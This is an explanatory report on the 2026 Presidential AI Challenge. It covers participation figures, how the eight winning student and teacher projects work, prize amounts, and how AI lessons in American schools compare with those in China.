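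Elementary groups are one possible explanation, since they had no size limit and a teacher could enter an entire class. The table shows how large those groups would have had to be for 20,000 students to make 2,500 projects, assuming that older teams averaged three students and that there were no teacher projects.

| Elementary projects | Students on older teams | Students left for elementary groups | Average elementary group |
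|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6,750 | 13,250 | 53 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | 15,500 | 15 or 16 |

The two official numbers are consistent if a fifth of the projects came from elementary schools and most of those involved a full class. If only a tenth came from elementary schools, the groups would have to be larger than almost any class. If the 2,500 projects include those by teachers, student teams submitted fewer projects and the average team was even larger, unless organizers also counted the children the competing teachers taught.

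The other likely explanation is that many students registered but never submitted anything. If teams, including elementary ones, averaged three students, the 20,000 registered students would have formed about 6,700 teams, and 2,500 projects would mean that fewer than four in ten teams submitted one. That would not be surprising for a voluntary contest with a ten-page submission and a deadline just after the winter holidays.

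The White House has not defined "participated," but its guidebook's calendar lists training from September 15 for "registered participants," who had not yet submitted a project and might never do so. It is therefore plausible, though not proven, that the 20,000 are registrations. Both explanations could be true, with some large classes and many unfinished projects.

Organizers could settle the question by publishing the number of Presidential Certificates of Participation, which went only to teams with a compliant project, but they do not appear to have done so. It is also unclear whether the 2,500 projects include all submissions or only those that passed the government's eligibility check.

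The 20,000 probably doesn't include the January Zoom audience, because just one class of 20 at each of the 2,600 schools would make 52,000 children.

### How large the contest was

US public schools have roughly 50 million students, and private schools and homeschooling add several million more. The 20,000 participants are equal to about 0.04 percent of public school enrollment, or one student in 2,500, so a typical American high school would have had none.

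That is a respectable start for the first year of a voluntary contest. IANS reported that Kratsios said participation had exceeded expectations, but the organizers do not seem to have announced a target to compare it with. The First Lady's statement that the Challenge was "broadly welcomed across our nation" is harder to support with these numbers. Participation in all 50 states shows that people across the country heard about the contest, but a single team was enough for a state to count.

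The small number of projects also made the early stages easier to win than people might expect of a national contest. If the overseas military schools had their own state-level titles, up to 480 state titles were available, so as many as one project in five could have become a state champion. The chances were even higher if some teams chose not to compete.

They also varied widely by state. California has about 12 percent of the US population and had 16 state places. If projects had come in proportion to population, California would have produced about 300, or 19 for each place, and Wyoming four or five for its eight places. Some champions in the smallest states probably had no rival in their class and first faced real competition at the regional final.

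Judging whether this happened requires the number of entries from each state, which neither the White House's announcement nor the speeches included. ORISE's pages list winners but give no participation figures, and no breakdown by family income or type of school has been published. The First Lady told the finalists that they "come from different backgrounds, schools, and communities," but the extent of those differences can't be measured without figures.

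According to the Energy Department's early rules, the registration form collected the name, city and state of each older student's school, and the city and state of each elementary group's leader. Officials should therefore be able to count participants by state in an afternoon, and could sort most of the schools into public, charter and private by looking up their names.

Income is harder to determine because the form did not ask about it. Officials could estimate it, at least for public schools, by matching the schools to federal poverty data. The estimate would be worth making because the contest favored children who had an adult with free evenings, a school willing to help and perhaps a nearby university with an NSF grant. If most of the 20,000 came from well-off suburbs, the Challenge mainly gave more practice to students who were already likely to encounter AI early. If many came from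 poor or rural schools, it reached students whom private coding camps do not, and the White House would have good reason to publish the figures.

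## The eight winning projects and how they work

The organizers named the winners but have published little else about who took part. *Melania Trump honors Indian American students for White House AI challenge* (Ramesh, 2026) reports 40 national finalists, the maximum under the rules. That is five for each of the eight classes, so each winner beat four other regional champions.

| Project | Class | School or group | What the team produced | Published testing |
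|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework Helper | Elementary, Track I | Alcoa Intermediate School, Alcoa, Tennessee | Proposal for an app | None |
| Friendzone Chatbot Bullying Prevention App | Elementary, Track II | Community group, Aldie, Virginia | Working app | None |
| SkillUp | Middle school, Track I | NorthStar Middle School, Sammamish, Washington | Proposal for an app | None |
| Using AI Models to Detect Urban Blight using Street-view Images | Middle school, Track II | Julia Landon College Preparatory School, Jacksonville, Florida | Working detection tool | None |
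| Utilizing Computer Vision for Hotel Room Identification in Criminal Investigations | High school, Track I | Upper Darby Senior High School, Drexel Hill, Pennsylvania | Proposal with a demonstration | None |
| IRIS: A Low-Cost Spatiotemporal AI Framework for Visually Impaired Navigation | High school, Track II | North Allegheny High School, Sewickley, Pennsylvania | Working navigation aid | None |
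| "AI Insect Detectives": Teaching Machine Learning Through Local Entomology | Educator, Track III(a) | Star Elementary School, Star, North Carolina | Lessons | Students analyzed their models' errors, no figures |
| AI-Augmented Molecular Design: An AI-Durable Module for AP Biology | Educator, Track III(b) | Camden Catholic High School, Cherry Hill, New Jersey | Course module | None |

The winners' announcements from the White House and ORISE contain no test results, so "working" in the table means only that the track required a working solution. The judges probably saw more, since the White House guidebook invited Track II teams and teachers to describe their testing. The public description of the blight detector and IRIS is little more than a title and a sentence from Langreo and Prothero, and these two students may not have used the usual methods for such systems.

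### AI Insect Detectives

Three of the winning student projects use computer vision, and the basic method is easiest to follow in a second-grade classroom. Carrie Robledo's students at Star Elementary School trained models to identify insects with Google's Teachable Machine, a free website that requires no programming. Training a model there takes four steps:

1. The children choose categories, such as ant and beetle, and collect photographs of each. The category is the photograph's label.
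2. A neural network, a program made of many simple calculations, converts each photograph into a long list of numbers. The numbers reflect edges, textures and shapes. Engineers trained this network in advance on a large collection of ordinary photographs, and it doesn't change during the lesson.
3. The website trains a small new classifier that works only on those lists. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get one score for "ant" and another for "beetle." Training adjusts the weights until the correct label usually has the higher score.
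4. When a child shows the camera a new insect, the website converts the two scores into percentages that add up to 100.

The usual way to convert scores to percentages is to raise the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divide each result by the sum of the results. If "ant" scores 2 and "beetle" scores 0, the results are about 7.4 and 1, so the screen shows 88 percent ant and 12 percent beetle.

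Because the large network is already trained, a class can get a usable model from a few dozen photographs in a few minutes. The children can then make it fail just as quickly, which is the more useful part of the lesson. If all their ants were photographed on a sidewalk and all their beetles on leaves, the classifier could tell them apart by the background alone, and would then label an ant on a leaf as a beetle. The children can fix this by adding photographs of ants on leaves and beetles on sidewalks.

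A model with only ant and beetle categories would make a different error if shown a butterfly. Its percentages must add up to 100 across the categories the children created, so it might label the butterfly 95 percent beetle. Seeing this teaches children that a confident answer can be wrong.

Clements and ven der Buhs recommend the tool in *Demystifying AI with Google Teachable Machine* because it shows students that a model is only as good as its training data. *Teaching Google's Teachable Machine to Elementary School Students* (2025) describes a fourth-grade version with paintings by Picasso, Van Gogh and others. The students kept some pictures out of training so that they could test the model on them. If they had tested it on the training pictures, a model that had merely memorized those pictures would have looked perfect.

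NSF reported that Robledo's second graders analyzed errors and improved their training data. Theirs is the only winning project with a public account of any testing, although NSF gave no accuracy figures and did not say what the children could explain afterward. Other schools can copy the lesson cheaply, but perhaps cannot do the same with Robledo's preparation for it. Robledo has worked in public education for more than 14 years and is a teacher leader on ElementaryAI, an NSF-funded project with North Carolina State University, according to a speaker profile on the conference website Sched.

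### Finding blight in street-view images

A student at Julia Landon College Preparatory School built a tool to find urban blight in street-view images, the photographs that companies such as Google take from cars. Urban blight is visible neglect, such as boarded windows, collapsing porches and trash in vacant lots. Cities usually find it through complaints and inspections. According to Langreo and Prothero, the tool is meant to help cities find blight faster and act earlier to improve public safety.

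The insect lesson covers most of the steps in building such a tool. A developer collects images by address, labels each one as blighted or not, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier gives each new image a score between 0 and 1, and the tool flags the property if the score is above a threshold the developer chooses.

Labels are harder to get right here than with insects because neighbors can disagree about whether tall grass is neglect or a wildflower garden. In *Human vs. Machine*, Gersey, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had ten people judge each of 325 street images from seven US cities, so researchers can measure how much people disagree before attributing the disagreement to the model. Alter (2026) used a more objective label in Detroit and Baltimore, training a model on building facades to predict whether a city would demolish a house within 48 months. Demolitions are recorded,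 but they also depend on a city's budget and priorities, so a model could learn where officials tend to order them.

The other difficulty is that most houses are fine. Imagine a city with 100,000 houses, of which 2,000 are blighted, and a tool that catches 90 percent of the blighted houses and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

| | Blighted | Not blighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
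| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The tool is right about 94.9 percent of the houses, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 98 percent. Only 1,800 of the tool's 6,700 flags, or 27 percent, are correct, so inspectors would waste nearly three visits out of four. Better measures of a blight detector are the share of its flags that are right and the share of blighted houses it finds. Raising the threshold usually improves the first and worsens the second.

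False positives do more harm than wasting an inspector's time if the city sends fines automatically. Peeling paint can mean that an elderly owner can't afford a painter. Street-view images can also be several years old, so the tool might flag a house that its owner has since repaired.

Researchers and companies were doing this work well before the contest. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) described an effort to build an index of urban change from Google's street images. Development Seed (2024), a mapping company, built a blight tracker that it presented as an early indicator of violent crime. Cities can also buy the service. City Detect offers cameras for municipal vehicles and software to find code violations (*How Cities Leverage AI-Driven Visual Blight Detection to Transform Communities*). Research has also moved beyond single-purpose classifiers. In *StreetLens*, Kim,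 Jang and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to assess neighborhoods from street images, a job that researchers have traditionally done by hand with detailed protocols.

The Jacksonville project is impressive for one middle school student, but the task isn't new, and without published results readers can't tell whether the student improved on earlier methods. The link to public safety also needs separate evidence, because a tool could find every boarded window in a city and still predict poorly where crimes will happen.

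### Matching a hotel room to its hotel

Traffickers often photograph their victims in hotel rooms. Identifying the hotel may help investigators learn where a victim has been and where to look next. Khandakar Mahin, then a senior at Upper Darby, proposed a tool that would compare such photographs from the dark web with images of 64,000 hotels, using details such as carpet patterns and headboards. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Upper Darby student was honored at the White House* (2026), Mahin also made a framework and a demonstration, which was more than Track I required.

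A classifier like the one in the insect lesson would need 64,000 categories here, and developers would have to retrain it whenever a hotel opened. Image-matching systems usually compare the lists of numbers directly instead.

To make the lists comparable, developers train the network on groups of three photographs, two from the same hotel and one from somewhere else. They adjust the network until the first two produce similar lists and the third produces a different one. After enough examples, the lists depend less on lighting and camera angle and more on what distinguishes one hotel's rooms from another's.

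A real list has hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the comparison:

| Photograph | List of numbers | Distance from the evidence photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | |
| Hotel A | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Hotel B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 | 1.14 |

The computer finds the ordinary geometric distance by subtracting the numbers in pairs, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Hotel A is much closer, so it goes to the top of the list. With 20 photographs per hotel, the computer would make 1.28 million such comparisons, which a modern machine can do quickly.

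The closest match may be wrong because hotel chains buy the same carpets and headboards for many branches, hotels renovate, and the victim may block much of the room in evidence photographs. It makes sense to give investigators a ranked list and let them compare window frames, outlets and other small details themselves. If the right hotel were usually among the first 100, investigators could rule out more than 99.8 percent of the database, even if the top match was often wrong. The result would be a lead to check, too weak to serve as proof on its own.

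Computer scientists have worked on this problem for years. In a public competition in 2021, developers received more than 97,000 room photographs from about 7,700 hotels and had to identify the hotels in 13,000 others. They could name five hotels for each photograph, earning full credit if the first was correct, half if the second was and one-fifth if the fifth was. Mahin's proposed database has about eight times as many hotels, so it would contain many more near-identical rooms. A good score in the competition would therefore not guarantee a good result at the larger scale.

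Mahin planned to use images from the internet, where hotels post bright, wide photographs of tidy rooms, but evidence photographs are often dark and taken from odd angles. Researchers built an app called TraffickCam to narrow this gap by having travelers photograph their own rooms, so Mahin's basic method was not new. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the proposal also included ideas for making the tool available to police nationwide. Those ideas may have been its more original part. The newspaper did not report how often the demonstration found the right hotel.

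### IRIS and the problem of time

IRIS, by Alexander Du of North Allegheny High School, is meant to help visually impaired people get around complicated urban areas at low cost. The word "spatiotemporal" in its title means "relating to both space and time." The system has to work quickly, because a pedestrian needs a warning before a bicycle arrives.

Navigation aids of this type usually begin with an object detector, which labels each object in an image, draws a box around it and gives a confidence score. A classifier, by contrast, gives one label to the whole image. The detector runs many times a second on video from a phone or a wearable camera. A second program, the tracker, links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the system treats a cyclist in ten successive frames as one moving cyclist.

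Tracking lets the system estimate danger with a single cheap camera, without measuring how far away an object is. An object coming straight toward the camera looks larger as it approaches, because its apparent height is inversely proportional to its distance. Suppose a cyclist's box grows from 100 to 125 pixels tall in half a second. The cyclist is now at 100/125, or 80 percent, of the earlier distance. Covering the first 20 percent took half a second, so at a steady speed the remaining 80 percent will take two seconds.

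It then has to select what to tell the user. A busy sidewalk contains dozens of objects, and a voice that announced them all would drown out the traffic noise that blind pedestrians rely on. A sensible design warns only about the few objects on a collision course. Delay is also a problem. At a normal walking speed, the user moves 1.4 meters closer to an obstacle during a one-second delay between the camera and the warning.

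Others had already worked on aids of this kind. *AI Guide Dog* (Jadhav, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses only an ordinary smartphone's camera to predict directions for the user. *Real-Time Assistive Navigation for the Visually Impaired* (2025) presents an approach meant for indoor and outdoor use. Two university projects became public only after the June final. In Duke University's *Data+: AI-Powered Hazard Detection for the Visually Impaired* (2026), a student team paired a phone with camera glasses to warn of obstacles and fast-approaching objects, partly because canes miss hazards at head height.

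Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* reports that in early tests, people who used the Mobilio app with a cane moved faster and hit significantly fewer obstacles than those who used Google Maps with a cane. This is good evidence for a navigation aid because a cane already prevents many collisions, and an aid is worth carrying only if it prevents more. No comparable results for IRIS are public, nor is there any public indication of whether visually impaired people tried it. Du may have done such tests and described them to the judges. Until they are published, IRIS is best regarded as a promising student prototype that nobody should rely on to cross a street.

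### Proteins and drug molecules in AP Biology

Bridget Blash, Regina Knowlton and An Nguyen wrote their module for AP Biology, a college-level course taught in American high schools. Students play lead scientists at a research startup. They survey the scientific literature on a biological pathway, then predict a protein's structure and test on a computer whether a small molecule might attach to it. The tools are free and run in a browser, so a student needs only an inexpensive laptop, according to Camden Catholic High School's *AI presidential challenge winners*.

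A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, the system the students use, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its development earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

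AlphaFold starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. Pairs of positions that change together are clues to the protein's shape. For example, if position 20 switches from a positive to a negative charge in some species, and position 85 switches the opposite way in the same species, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because opposite charges attract. A neural network trained on known structures combines many such clues to predict the atoms' coordinates. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error was about one ten-billionth of a meter, less than the width of a carbon atom.

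It also gives each part of the protein a confidence score from 0 to 100. Students need to check this score because low-scoring parts can look as solid in the picture as the rest. Some low-scoring stretches have no fixed shape in nature.

The second stage, molecular docking, estimates whether a small molecule such as a drug would fit into a pocket on the protein. The program turns and bends the molecule in the pocket, trying thousands of positions. It scores each one by how strongly the molecule and protein should attract each other, then reports the best. Scores are often in units of energy, and lower numbers mean a tighter fit, so a molecule at −9 looks better than one at −6. But errors of two or more units are common, and most docking programs treat the protein as rigid or nearly rigid. A molecule with a good score therefore still needs to be tested in the laboratory.

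The teachers appear to have built the course around these weaknesses. "AI-durable" seems to mean that students cannot finish the work by handing it to a chatbot, and the school said it deliberately kept the module to areas where AI needs human checking. Students can check the results against their literature survey. If the best position is on the wrong side of the protein, far from the site identified in published research, a student who did the reading might notice.

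The school's claim that students are developing skills "previously inaccessible at the high school level" is harder to assess, because the school published no test scores and did not say how many students had taken the module. The browser tools make the software accessible, but students still need to know a good deal of biology to understand the output.

### Homework Helper, SkillUp and Friendzone

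The elementary students from Alcoa found that many local children struggled with math homework and had no parent who could help. They proposed an app that would ask guiding questions without giving the answer, and later extended it to other subjects. It would also show when to start each assignment, based on the student's weekly schedule, a feature meant to set it apart from existing tutors such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo.

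Tennessee Firefly's *Alcoa Intermediate School AI Club Wins $10,000 National Award* reported that the students used Google Gemini to create a "Gem," a version of the chatbot that follows a user's written instructions. Unlike the work of Robledo's second graders, this involves no training, because the underlying model stays the same. Such instructions are easy to write but hard to enforce, so a proper test would have children beg for the answer, claim that the teacher allows it, or submit guesses until one is right. The Alcoa students have not reported such a test, but they had good reason to wait, since the app was still a concept in June. The University of Tennessee, whose AI researcher Anne Ho advised them, had applied for a grant to develop it.

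Tennessee Firefly wrote that the students entered the proposal track because of their ages, but the rules let elementary groups build something, as the Aldie group did.

Descriptions of SkillUp differ. Langreo and Prothero describe it as an app that helps people repair things they might otherwise throw away, while Ramesh describes a platform for personalized learning and skill development. Both could be partly right if the app teaches repair skills, but the first is more useful because it is more specific. SkillUp was a Track I entry, so it did not have to be built yet. An app that gives repair advice would need to recognize repairs that amateurs should not attempt, such as work on gas lines or the inside of a microwave oven.

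Friendzone carries the greatest risk of the three. Five elementary students in Virginia made it to give children a safe space to describe a situation, understand their feelings and get advice about bullying. A shy child may well tell a chatbot something they would not yet tell a teacher, but the danger is that they then tell no one else.

To be safe, such a chatbot would first need a reliable way to bring in an adult, because a child who mentions a weapon, abuse at home or wanting to die needs a person quickly. It should also never promise to keep secrets. Another contest entry, CareBot, made by fourth graders at Stowers Elementary School in Georgia, helps children handle small conflicts themselves and directs serious concerns to adults, according to Tackaberry (2026), in *Department of War Education Activity recognizes 2026 Presidential AI Challenge state champions*. Friendzone may do the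 same, but the public descriptions don't mention it.

School counselors would also have to test the app before children used it. They could write several hundred messages like those children send, with misspellings, jokes and hints, and count how many emergencies the chatbot missed. They should check its ordinary advice too, since telling a child to confront a bully can make things worse. The app would need to protect privacy as well, because children would type in the names of classmates who hadn't consented. Federal law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service for children under 13 collects personal information.

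Finally, the app should encourage children to talk to friends and family rather than replace them. Langreo and Prothero noted that in May 2026, a month before the ceremony, the US surgeon general's office warned that using chatbots for companionship harms young people. Even a professional company would struggle to meet all these conditions, so if the app falls short, the responsibility lies with the adults who decide whether to release it, not with the children.

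### How much the winners received

The contest's prize rule gives $10,000 to each winning elementary group and $10,000 to each member of the other teams. Particle.news' *Melania Trump Honors Winners of Presidential AI Challenge at White House* instead reported a $10,000 prize for each student team. The two versions differ less than they seem to:

| Team | Under the published rule | At $10,000 per student team |
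|---|---|---|
| Homework Helper (elementary group) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Friendzone (elementary group) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| SkillUp (three students) | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Urban blight (one student) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Hotel identification (one student) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| IRIS (one student) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **All student teams** | **$80,000** | **$60,000** |
| AI Insect Detectives (one teacher) | $10,000 | not reported |
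| AP Biology module (three teachers) | $30,000 | not reported |
| **All eight teams** | **$120,000** | |

Whether the prize is paid per person or per team matters for only one student team, SkillUp, which should have received $30,000 under the published per-person rule. That rule is a better source than Particle.news, which summarizes other outlets' reporting and may have mistaken a payment per person for a payment per team. Education Week (2025) gave the same terms as the rule when the contest opened.

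Mahin told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the award came with a $22,500 prize, which fits neither version and is $12,500 more than the rule provides for a student working alone. The difference could be the value of the cloud credits and other items that sponsors gave to national champions, although the newspaper did not break the amount down. The best estimate of the total cash remains $120,000, but the prizes were worth well above that if every champion received similar extras.

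## Was the United States catching up with China? AI lessons in the two countries' schools

In *ה'איינשטיינים הקטנים' של מלניה* ("Melania's 'Little Einsteins'"), published on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat the day after the White House ceremony, Shpitz (2026) called the Challenge a direct response to technological competition with China. Shpitz writes that AI is an official part of the curriculum in China's elementary and high schools. It is compulsory in big cities such as Beijing, and children learn about image recognition and machine learning from a young age. According to the page's summary, the United States is trying to catch up.

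Shpitz was mostly right about the Chinese curriculum and the big cities. The claims about why the contest exists and whether American schools are behind have much less support.

The White House has consistently talked about keeping a lead, and Shpitz reported that the First Lady asked students to maintain it. The article also warns that America could lose its advantage if it is late in building a "human infrastructure," which implies that it is still ahead. A country can be ahead in developing AI and still be behind in teaching children about it.

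No public evidence shows that officials created the contest in response to Chinese schools. Shpitz quoted no American official on China, Trump named no other country in his order, and the First Lady did not mention China on June 9. China's Education Ministry published its guidance in December 2024, and Beijing announced its lessons in March 2025, a month before Trump signed the order. This timing makes a response possible but does not prove one. Langreo and Prothero write that US competitiveness in AI has been a major focus of the administration, so rivalry with China was probably part of the background.

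### What the Chinese government requires

AI was in China's school plans long before the Challenge. A national AI strategy from 2017 proposed AI courses for elementary and secondary schools, according to *AI core competencies evaluation for elementary and secondary school students* (2026). In 2022 the Education Ministry included AI in the national standard for information technology in the nine years of compulsory schooling. Huanqiu's *基础教育如何拥抱智能时代* (2026) ("How basic education can embrace the intelligent age") reported that Li Ming, an official in the ministry's textbook bureau, recalled that this had seemed up to date until ChatGPT appeared soon afterward. The high school information technology course also has an AI module. Shpitz was therefore right about the curriculum's official status, but that status is weak evidence of how many AI lessons children get.

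The Chinese Ministry of Education's main instructions to schools on AI are in *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools*, a notice dated November 18, 2024. The ministry aims to "basically universalize" AI education by 2030. It did not set a national number of hours for AI lessons. It told schools to cover AI within existing subjects such as information technology, science and labor education, and encouraged local authorities to create their own courses. It also told local governments to spend more, train teachers and give extra help to rural schools.

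Much of this is no more binding than Trump's order, with many instructions to "encourage" and "explore." But the ministry also told local education departments to include AI in their assessments of school quality, so a principal who ignores the notice may get a worse evaluation. Trump's order carries no such risk for American principals, though those who ignore it may lose an advantage in a grant competition.

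Two guides followed in May 2025, one on AI education in general and the other on generative AI. In April 2026 the ministry and four other government bodies issued the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which calls for schools to offer AI courses "fully, in sufficient quantity, and with high quality." The ministry again left the number of hours to local authorities, but promised to guide them on requirements for each level of schooling. It also plans national standards for teachers' AI literacy and wants AI included in teacher qualification exams. A month later the authorities released a four-volume AI literacy handbook, ranging from illustrated stories for young children to advanced applications for high school students, according to Man in *The silicon blackboard*.

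The deadline is still 2030. Wang (2026) reported in *2026,教育改革释放哪些信号?* ("What signals does education reform send in 2026?") that officials at a national education conference in January 2026 called for AI education to spread faster at all levels. This suggests that some schools were not yet teaching it. Shpitz's statement that China has already embedded AI deep in its education system is ahead of the government's own timetable.

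That statement could also refer to using AI to run schools, which is separate from teaching children about it. The action plan covers lesson preparation, grading, tutoring, exam supervision and analysis of classroom behavior. State broadcaster CGTN's *From robots to reality* shows students in Hangzhou wearing headbands meant to sense brain activity. Such examples may not be typical. In *China's AI Education Experiment*, ChinaTalk looked into three schools that the technology company Alibaba had praised for monitoring students' emotions or attention. It found no other source confirming the claim about one school and thought another looked like a publicity stunt.

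### How a Beijing rule became a "national" one

Cities and provinces set the compulsory hours. Beijing's took effect in September 2025 in more than 1,400 schools, from the first year of primary school to the last year of high school, according to *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (Zou, 2025). When the city announced the plan, Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025) reported that schools could teach AI separately or within other subjects.

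Some other places require more:

| Place | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 8 class hours a year in every grade |
| Hangzhou | 10 class hours a year |
| Guangdong province | 6 hours a year in grades 1–4, 10 in grades 5–9, and one every two weeks in grades 10–11 |
| Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong | 3 class hours a term in grades 1–2 and one every two weeks in grades 3–8 |

The Hangzhou figure is from *China's Hangzhou makes AI classes compulsory in schools amid nationwide push* (Sarkar, 2025). The provincial figures are from *China's approach to AI Education in Schools* (Australian Department of Education, 2025), a summary by the education section of Australia's embassy in Beijing. The Guangzhou figures are from the city's own plan, *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施* ("Measures to deepen the integration of AI and education"; Guangzhou Education Bureau).

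These are small amounts of time. A Chinese class hour usually lasts 40 or 45 minutes, so a child in Beijing is guaranteed five to six hours of AI lessons a year, or about one lesson every five weeks. Guangzhou's older children get more than twice that. Guangdong's rule matters more nationally than Beijing's because the province has about six times as many people.

Several foreign outlets reported Beijing's rule as a national one. Asia Education Review's *China Makes AI Lessons Compulsory for Every Student from Age Six* said that China would require all students to take eight hours of AI lessons a year, though it named the Beijing Municipal Education Commission as the policy's source. The New Nation's *China makes AI education mandatory for all 6-year-olds from this Sep* (2025) did not mention the commission. The mistake is easy to make because journalists often write "Beijing" when they mean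 the Chinese government. It greatly overstates the rule's reach, since fewer than 1 percent of China's roughly 200,000 primary and secondary schools are in Beijing.

Shpitz avoided this error by writing that AI lessons are compulsory in big cities, which is correct for Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou. But readers told only that the lessons are compulsory would probably imagine far more than one every five weeks.

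### What children do in the lessons

China's national guides set different aims for each age group and limit what younger children may do with chatbots and image generators. The table lists the limits from the Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), the aims as the Australian Department of Education summarized them, and examples from Beijing classrooms.

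| Level | Aim | Generative AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Try out smart devices, simple tools and visual programming | No independent use of open-ended generators | Fifth graders make faces at a camera and see whether a program labels them happy, surprised or angry |
| Junior high | Learn the basics of machine learning and build simple AI agents | Some analysis of the logic of AI-generated content | Eighth and ninth graders design "intelligent study companions" |
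| Senior high | Build simple models and consider AI's effects on society | Exploration combined with technical principles | Students study image recognition and write a program that checks people in by their faces |

The primary and senior high examples come from *北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育* ("Beijing promotes general AI education citywide"), a People's Daily report (Huang and Li, 2025). The fifth-grade lesson resembles the one on insects that won a prize in the Challenge, and could teach something similar about errors. The program will label a child who pretends to be angry as "angry," because it recognizes the expression and has no information about the feeling behind it. Whether children learn this depends on whether the teacher points it out.

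Michigan Public's *In China, AI is no longer optional for some kids* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a primary school where third graders learn the basics, fourth graders work on data and coding, and fifth graders study algorithms and AI agents. Their teacher, Wang Le, said the lessons prepare children for life and strengthen the country by securing "a future pool of skilled professionals." The White House gives similar reasons for its own policy.

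The Chinese ministry's ban on generative AI covers only independent use, so a class supervised by a teacher is presumably allowed. In one Beijing primary school, children reading a story about a kitten typed descriptions of its mischief into an image generator. The Challenge ended up with a similar rule, which let elementary students use suitable tools under an adult's direct supervision. Chinese local authorities are also supposed to keep a "whitelist" of approved tools for schools, which no American authority could do for the whole country.

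The ministry even suggests that students confide in an AI assistant about anxiety over their studies, as long as teachers and parents guide and supervise them. Friendzone, the winning chatbot from Virginia, is based on a similar idea.

Children's use of AI at home is harder to control. *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* (Zou, 2026) reports on a survey of over 8,500 respondents, which found that more than 60 percent of Chinese primary and secondary students had used AI by the summer of 2025. It also found that 71 percent used it for homework. This must mean 71 percent of those who had used AI, because otherwise more students would have used it for homework than had used it at all. The researchers finished the survey before Beijing's compulsory lessons began, so students had not needed those lessons to start using AI.

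### Teachers, computers and the countryside

Finding teachers for Beijing's required eight hours of AI lessons takes longer than setting the requirement. Information technology teachers do most of the teaching. Huang and Li report that the city trained about 130 leading teachers in July 2025, fewer than one for every ten schools, and then sent teams of trainers around the districts. It also provided 160 sets of teaching materials, each with a video of about 15 minutes, a guide and a worksheet. A teacher who knows little about AI could fill a third of the class hour with the video and the rest with the worksheet. That would meet the requirement, but the teacher might not be able to answer a child who asks why the program made a mistake.

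China as a whole has a "critical shortage" of specialized AI teachers, according to the OECD's *AI Education Bachelor's Programme at Beijing Normal University* (2026). The university's new degree is the first in China to train them, and most of its students won't start teaching for several years.

Chinese teachers use AI themselves. In an assessment of 530,000 teachers in 19 provinces and other regions, only 3.41 percent had never used an AI tool, and 14.77 percent used one every day, according to Xiamen University's *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid* (2026). It also found that the gap in digital skills between city and countryside was narrowing. But using AI to prepare a lesson is much easier than explaining to children how it works.

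Equipment is still a serious problem in rural areas, where about half of China's children go to school. Schools are supposed to have one computer for every 15 students, but ChinaTalk cites a 2024 research review that found a rural shortfall of 8.5 million computers. One school in Gansu, a poor province in the northwest, reportedly spent two-thirds of its budget on internet fees. In the most remote places, one underqualified teacher may teach every subject to 20 children of many different ages. An order to add AI lessons will not change much there without funding.

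Local governments pay about 85 percent of the cost of public education in China, close to the 87 percent that state and local governments pay in the United States. In both countries, national leaders announce goals for AI in schools and leave most of the cost to lower levels of government. The city of Beijing is wealthy enough to afford this, but it has still arranged for central districts, universities and companies to help its ten outer districts. For *Revisiting Techno-Optimism*, Liu and Zhang spent six months studying three primary schools, in the technology center of Shenzhen, suburban Anqing and rural Shangluo. They found systemic inequalities in AI education, but they interviewed only 25 people, so the study can illustrate the gap but can't measure it nationwide.

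### Counting lessons and measuring learning

Chinese officials have published figures on schools, hours and teaching materials, but apparently no national results on what children have learned. In its 2024 notice, the ministry asked only that officials "explore" adding AI literacy to the national monitoring of education quality. *Beijing schools to launch AI classes* (Yang, 2025) reports that Beijing includes AI skills in students' overall assessments. Those assessments could eventually provide data for one city. *AI core competencies evaluation for elementary and secondary school students* proposes a way to test Chinese students' AI skills.

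The 87.7 percent figure in Chen (2026), *北京:截至2025年底,各类学校人工智能应用覆盖率达87.7%* ("Beijing: AI applications cover 87.7 percent of schools of all types by end of 2025"), measures the use of AI in schools, which could include grading software or a chatbot for teachers. It does not measure the share of students who have had AI lessons.

ChinaTalk expects reliable evidence to remain scarce. The ministry's 2025 policy paper on AI in education does not define success, so local officials can choose their own measures after they see how a project turned out. Every academic ChinaTalk interviewed for its report said that research in rural schools had become difficult.

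### What American schools teach

The United States has no national minimum for AI lessons, and the federal government has no power to set one. States can write AI into their standards, and districts can choose whether to add courses. States can also restrict how schools use AI. Langreo and Prothero report that Utah recently banned it for grading and for "essential decisions" about students, the same year the Chinese ministry called for more automated grading.

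The best available estimate of how many American schools teach AI comes from a survey by the research center of Education Week, a newspaper about schools. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 499 teachers, principals and district leaders in December 2025 and January 2026, asking whether students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. The results are in Langreo (2026), in *Are AI Literacy Lessons Now the Norm?*:

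| Students | Educators who said students in their district got AI lessons |
|---|---|
| High school | Nearly 8 in 10 |
| Grades 6–8 | 73 percent |
| Grades 4–5 | Nearly 4 in 10 |
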